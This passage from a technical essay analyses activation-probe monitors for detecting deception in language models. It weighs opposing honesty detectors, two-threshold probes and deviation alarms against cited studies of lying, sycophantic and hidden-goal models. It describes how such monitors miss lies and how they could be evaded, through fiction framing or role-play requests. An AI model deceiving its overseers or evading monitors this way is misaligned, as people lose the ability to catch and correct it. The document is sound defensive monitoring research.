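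The opposing detector fires on 50% of the non-deceptive answers and 1% of the deceptive ones. We assume for now that the two detectors make errors independently once we know whether an answer is deceptive. The 1,000 answers then divide as follows.

| Deception detector | Opposing detector | Deceptive answers | Other answers | Chance of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Silent | 59.4 | 4.5 | 93% |
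| Fires | Fires | 0.6 | 4.5 | 12% |
| Silent | Fires | 0.4 | 445.5 | 0.09% |
| Silent | Silent | 39.6 | 445.5 | 8.2% |

With one detector, all 931 silent answers have the same 4.3% risk of being deceptive. A second detector splits them into two groups. About 446 have positive evidence of honesty, and only about one in 1,100 of these is deceptive. The other 485 have little evidence either way, and their 8.2% risk is close to the initial 10%.

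The opposing detector narrows the search for the 40 missed lies from 931 answers to 485, which contain nearly all of them. It does not catch any of the lies itself, so someone still has to examine those 485 answers, perhaps with a slower and more expensive monitor.

This result depends heavily on the opposing detector's 1% error rate. When the detector fires, it divides the odds of deception by 0.50/0.01, or 50. If it fired on 5% of deceptive answers instead of 1%, it would divide the odds by only 10, and the 0.09% would become 0.45%.

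### When both detectors fail on the same lies

Real detectors are unlikely to err independently, especially if they read the same activations. The important number is how often the opposing detector fires on lies that the deception detector misses.

| Share of missed lies on which the opposing detector fires | Chance of deception if only the opposing detector fires | Chance of deception if both are silent |
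|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.09% | 8.2% |
| 2.5% | 0.22% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The other detector misses 40% of lies. If the opposing detector really fires on only 1% of all lies, and all of those errors fall among the missed lies, it fires on 2.5% of them. This is the worst case, so correlation alone has a limited effect in this example.

The opposing detector would have to fire on at least 4% of all lies to reach the 10% row, and on at least 20% to reach the 50% row. This could happen if the lies in real use differ from those in the test. In the 50% row, the opposing detector fires as often on missed lies as on honest answers, so it adds no information when the first detector doesn't fire.

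A developer can measure this rate directly, but it takes many examples. If the opposing detector does not fire on any of 300 lies that the deception detector missed, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If the deception detector misses 40% of lies, the developer needs to test it on about 750 to collect 300 misses.

### What a low score means

Using the low scores of an existing deception probe to detect honesty would be simpler than adding an opposing channel. But a low score indicates only that an input resembles the probe's negative training examples, which often cover a narrower category than honesty.

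Many deception probes follow the instruction-pair method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in 2025, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains. The researchers give the model the same true statement as its own response twice, once after a system prompt that asks for honesty and once after one that asks for dishonesty, so only the instruction differs. They leave out the last five tokens so the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this design to 306 facts.

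A low score on such a probe means that the activations resemble those of a model told to be honest. The training examples don't include models that are honest without being told to be, or text to which honesty is irrelevant, so the training doesn't determine how either should score.

Other probes have different negative examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes and identifies their training data as the biggest difference between them. One was trained on 129,776 responses to questions about the location of cities. Another was trained on a single pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no". Low scores on these two probes probably mean different things.

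Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this can go wrong even when a probe looks perfect in testing. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, and another player asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be measuring either one.

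With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still carried the truth. The first result alone could look as if the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

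The second probe had the advantage of learning from about twice as many examples, including some lies labelled with the truth. It may also have read the true bit from a stored copy of the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the bit was still recoverable, but not that the model used or believed it.

Testing on honest conversations would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, two probes for Llama 3.1 8B were both 100% accurate on ally conversations with the same prompt, but on the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

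An opposing detector could fail in this way if all its examples of honesty came from tasks that called for honesty. It might learn to recognise when a model is doing what the task requires, and then fire on a lie that the task requires. The reversed scores that Moustafa and colleagues found could have a similar cause, but Jayabahu did not test any explanation of other researchers' results.

A monitor can also label anything unfamiliar "honest" by default. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B to sort answers into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. Some were trained on answers the model gave when told to deceive, and others on spontaneous deception, in which the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive.

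| Training examples | Test examples | Fabrications correct | Omissions correct | Honest answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% | 77% | 95% |

The probe in the second row classified 99.5% of honest answers correctly but misclassified most of the deceptive ones, so it was probably labeling nearly everything honest. These accuracies don't show how many fabrications it labeled as omissions. Training on spontaneous deception worked much better, perhaps because its signs are subtler or because a language model's noisier labels kept the probe from relying on details of the prompts. An opposing detector therefore needs to be tested on spontaneous lies, and its accuracy on honest answers alone is weak evidence that it works.

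### Whether opposites share a line

Using one probe for both jobs would make more sense if models represented honesty and deception as two ends of one line, with irrelevant text in between. A difference-in-means direction cannot establish this, because the method gives a direction with two ends for any two groups, even texts on tax law and bread recipes. Better evidence comes from testing the direction on new kinds of examples, checking where a third group falls along it, or finding separate directions for honesty and deception.

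#### Persona vectors

Persona vectors apply the difference-in-means method to character traits. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging a trait and the other suppressing it. It also writes 40 questions, half for finding the vector and half for testing it. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two kinds of prompt.

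Feng and colleagues found separate vectors for opposite traits, such as "outgoing" and "solitary", that pointed in strongly opposite directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method guarantees the result if a prompt that suppresses outgoing behaviour makes the model act solitary. In that case, both vectors come from comparing the same two groups in opposite orders.

Steering gave less symmetrical results, which shows that two vectors can point in opposite directions without having equal and opposite effects. Adding the "careless" vector raised the score for carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8 out of 100. Adding the "self-interested" vector at the same strength raised self-interest only from 7.7 to 12.6, and doubling the strength raised it to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training.

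An interface in *Neural Transparency* (2025) already labels both ends of persona vectors. Its sycophancy vector runs from "sycophantic" to "honest", and its hallucination vector from "hallucinatory" to "truthful". To test the scores, the researchers measured how much of the variation in each came from the trait level specified in a system prompt. The share was 73% to 90% for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The scores for honesty and truthfulness were therefore among the least reliable.

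The label "honest" is also doubtful because a model can resist flattering the user and still say something false. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared directions for sycophancy and truthfulness in Gemma 3 and found an average cosine of −0.22, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Steering towards truthfulness made the model's answers more accurate but did not make it less sycophantic.

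#### Truth and negation

Testing a probe on negated statements is a cleaner way to check whether it detects truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

In layers 4 to 10 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. This would happen if the probes detected whether the city and country match, because a match makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

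Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models represent truth in two dimensions. A general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", and a second direction reverses for statements that contain it. Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two changes with depth. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, and the general direction dominated in later layers. A developer who chose an early layer could therefore build a probe whose two ends swap meanings whenever a sentence contains "not".

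Even a direction that handles negation may be unable to represent statements that are neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made up entities to produce statements whose truth no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

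If truth and falsehood were two ends of one line, the invented statements should fall in the middle. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allowed for this with ordinary two-way probes by counting a statement as "neither" unless the probe assigned it exactly one of the two labels. The probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false.

They then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither". The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, and the probes that transferred best to new subjects had the least opposed directions. For those probes, the effective rank of the two directions averaged 1.93, where 1 would mean that they lie on a single line and 2 is the maximum. This is good evidence that true and false do not lie on a single line for simple facts about cities, medicines and word meanings, but it concerns statements that a model reads, not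 lies that it tells.

#### Honesty and lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one direction works for several kinds of truth and lying. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world or facts within fiction, worked well on the other four. But these probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

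They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. In this test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. This definition of lying is debatable, but it separates what is true from what the user expects.

A probe trained on all the categories together did well on each of them, so honest and dishonest answers separate along a common direction across many situations. Training on one kind of example is a poor way to find that direction. Steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, so the model might not use it to decide what to say.

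The direction can also change during training. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the kinds of truth, the AUROC for sycophantic lies was 0.74 in the original 70B model and 0.62 in the version trained for chat. A developer would therefore need to recheck both ends of a probe after further training.

Experiments with a neutral condition suggest another arrangement. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements under prompts that demanded honesty, deception, or neither. Sparse autoencoders showed that the models' representations looked similar under the honest and neutral prompts, while deceptive instructions caused a large shift, especially in early and middle layers.

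This fits the idea that honesty is the normal state and deception is a departure from it. If so, an instruction to be honest may leave little for an opposing detector to find. But the models still answered most questions correctly in the neutral condition, so that condition was not neutral about honesty and does not show where a bread recipe would fall.

#### Harmful and harmless requests

The evidence about harm is less direct. The steering experiments by Zhu and colleagues show that moving one way along a direction can make a model safer, but not whether a request the model has judged harmless lies at the opposite end from a harmful one.

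The ethical statements in Ying and colleagues' experiment come a little closer, because they contrast acceptable conduct, such as telling a jury the correct information, with unacceptable conduct. A probe trained on them also separated true statements from false ones. Acceptable and unacceptable conduct may therefore lie along a single line, but that line overlaps with the one for truth, so a low reading would not show whether conduct or truth caused it.

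A direct test would compare requests the model judges harmful, requests it has considered and judged harmless, and requests that raise no question of harm. If the last group fell between the other two, a signed probe could separate all three.

### One signed probe with two thresholds

The design that needs no extra computation uses a single probe and treats high scores as signs of deception, low scores as signs of honesty, and scores in between as uncertain. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe already works this way for cyberattacks.

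With the error rates from the worked example, this design would do nearly as well as two independent detectors. An answer below the lower threshold would have a 0.22% chance of being deceptive, and one between the thresholds would have an 8.1% chance. Most of the benefit in that example therefore comes from having a region for uncertain cases, which doesn't require a second detector.

Those error rates are hard to get on unfamiliar text. For example, the probes gave confident scores to statements about invented cities that should have scored in the middle. A low deception score could come from honesty, an instruction to be honest, or text unlike anything in the training data. Developers have tested two-threshold monitors for misuse, but those tests don't establish that a low score on a deception probe means honesty.

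A latent in a signed dictionary could replace the probe, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the blinded audit, the two sides of a latent rarely had opposite meanings. In artificial tests by Wieciech and colleagues, a single signed latent could represent a pair of opposite features when only one pair was active at a time. Real activations combine many features at once, and when two or more pairs were active together in the tests, fewer than 5% of the pairs still had a latent that clearly represented them.

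The other problem is how to combine many latents into one alarm. Adding up their signals can hide a strong signal from one latent among small fluctuations in hundreds of others. The signed dictionaries detected artificial shifts almost perfectly when the alarm used the largest signal from any latent. In an earlier version that added up the signals, detection was about 67% in the largest dictionary, though that version also did not control the size of the shifts.

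### Two separately trained detectors

Separate detectors for honesty and deception can each have their own direction, layer and training examples, so the two concepts need not lie on one line. If only one detector fires, that is evidence for the concept it detects. If neither fires, there is little evidence either way. If both fire, a reviewer should check the answer, because a long answer may be honest in one sentence and deceptive in another, or one of the detectors may be wrong.

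The three probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained are the closest test of this design. Together they classified statements more accurately than two-way probes and transferred better to other subjects. Pushing the models' activations along the probes' direction for "true" changed the probability of the correct ending, relative to a random one, by 0.44 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.16 for a difference-in-means direction. For factual statements, separate detectors have worked better than one line. This evidence doesn't establish whether they would work as well for deception.

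Running another linear probe takes little compute, but collecting examples of honesty is harder. Admitting a mistake and reporting a missing file are clear examples. A correct answer to a simple question is also honest, but it may leave no distinctive trace. In the worked example, the opposing detector fires on half of all non-deceptive answers. If it fired on only 5% of them, and still on 1% of lies, it would clear 45 answers in 1,000 instead of 446, and the chance that a cleared answer was deceptive would be 0.9% instead of 0.09%.

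The main danger is that both detectors learn the same shortcut. If all the examples of deception come from prompts that request deception, and all the examples of honesty come from prompts that request honesty, the pair may behave like one probe with two outputs. Jayabahu's results suggest including examples where the honest answer differs from the expected one. Training the detectors on different kinds of lie could also help, but confirming this would require measuring the rate on missed lies.

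### Comparing a feature with its expected level

Both designs above check for a positive sign of honesty. A monitor could instead predict how active a feature should be in a given context and raise an alarm if it is much less active than predicted. This approach suits detecting a failure to recognize harm, because a harm latent should be inactive on most text.

For each context c, the monitor needs an expected activation μ(c) and a typical variation σ(c). The deviation of an observed activation a is

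deviation = (a − μ(c)) / σ(c)

Suppose similar dangerous requests usually activate a harm feature at about 4, with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 0.5 on such a request is 3.5 standard deviations below average and could raise an alarm. If the feature normally stays at 0 on recipes, a reading of 0 on a recipe is expected. The omitted-stimulus response in the retina depends on context in a similar way.

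Earlier studies contain some parts of this design. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that express a trait, prompts that express its opposite and neutral prompts, which gives each reading a reference point other than zero. Long and colleagues similarly measured how far deceptive instructions moved a model from its neutral state. Research on circuits uses paired prompts for the same purpose. None of these studies tested an alarm for a feature that falls below the level its context predicts, so the design remains a proposal.

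The monitor would need enough examples of each kind of context to estimate what is normal, and its estimates would be least reliable for rare or new requests. If it created a reference by running the model on a second version of the prompt, it could also double the computation required.

The monitor would fail more seriously if the prediction shared the feature's weakness. Suppose an attacker keeps the harm feature inactive by disguising a dangerous request as fiction. If the predictor also classifies the request as fiction, it will predict a low value that matches the feature's actual value, and the monitor will detect no mismatch. The prediction has to come from a source that the disguise does not affect, such as a separate model that receives the request without the story around it.

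### A feature that is normally on

The last design monitors a feature that stays active during normal operation and raises an alarm when that feature becomes inactive. Statistically, this is an ordinary detector with its sign reversed, so its misses and false alarms are calculated the same way. But if a failure suppresses the monitored feature, this design raises an alarm, whereas an ordinary detector whose deception latent is suppressed misses the lie.

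Language models contain some features that are on by default, such as the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But those features turn off whenever the model recognises a name, so they usually turn off for harmless reasons. A useful safety feature would have to stay on during nearly all harmless activity.

A model's usual assistant character is one candidate. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an analysis of activations for 275 roles, which found that the roles differed mainly in how close they were to the default assistant, a dimension called the "assistant axis". A monitor could raise an alarm when the model moves too far from the assistant end. This proposal is based on how the roles are arranged, and the analysis did not measure how well such an alarm would detect deception.

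One axis may also capture too little of the variation between roles. Explaining 70% of that variation took four dimensions in Gemma and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Two roles could be equally close to the assistant on one axis and still differ in other ways that matter.

False alarms could be frequent because users often ask models to play villains, write dialogue or adopt an unusual style. A developer could turn the alarm off during role-play, but an attacker could then avoid the alarm by asking for role-play.

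Treating normal behaviour as safe is the more dangerous error. The model that steered business customers towards a particular cloud provider behaved normally with free users, even though it still had its hidden goal. A model can also give a false answer while keeping to its usual polite, helpful character, and an alarm that detects only departures from that character would not go off.
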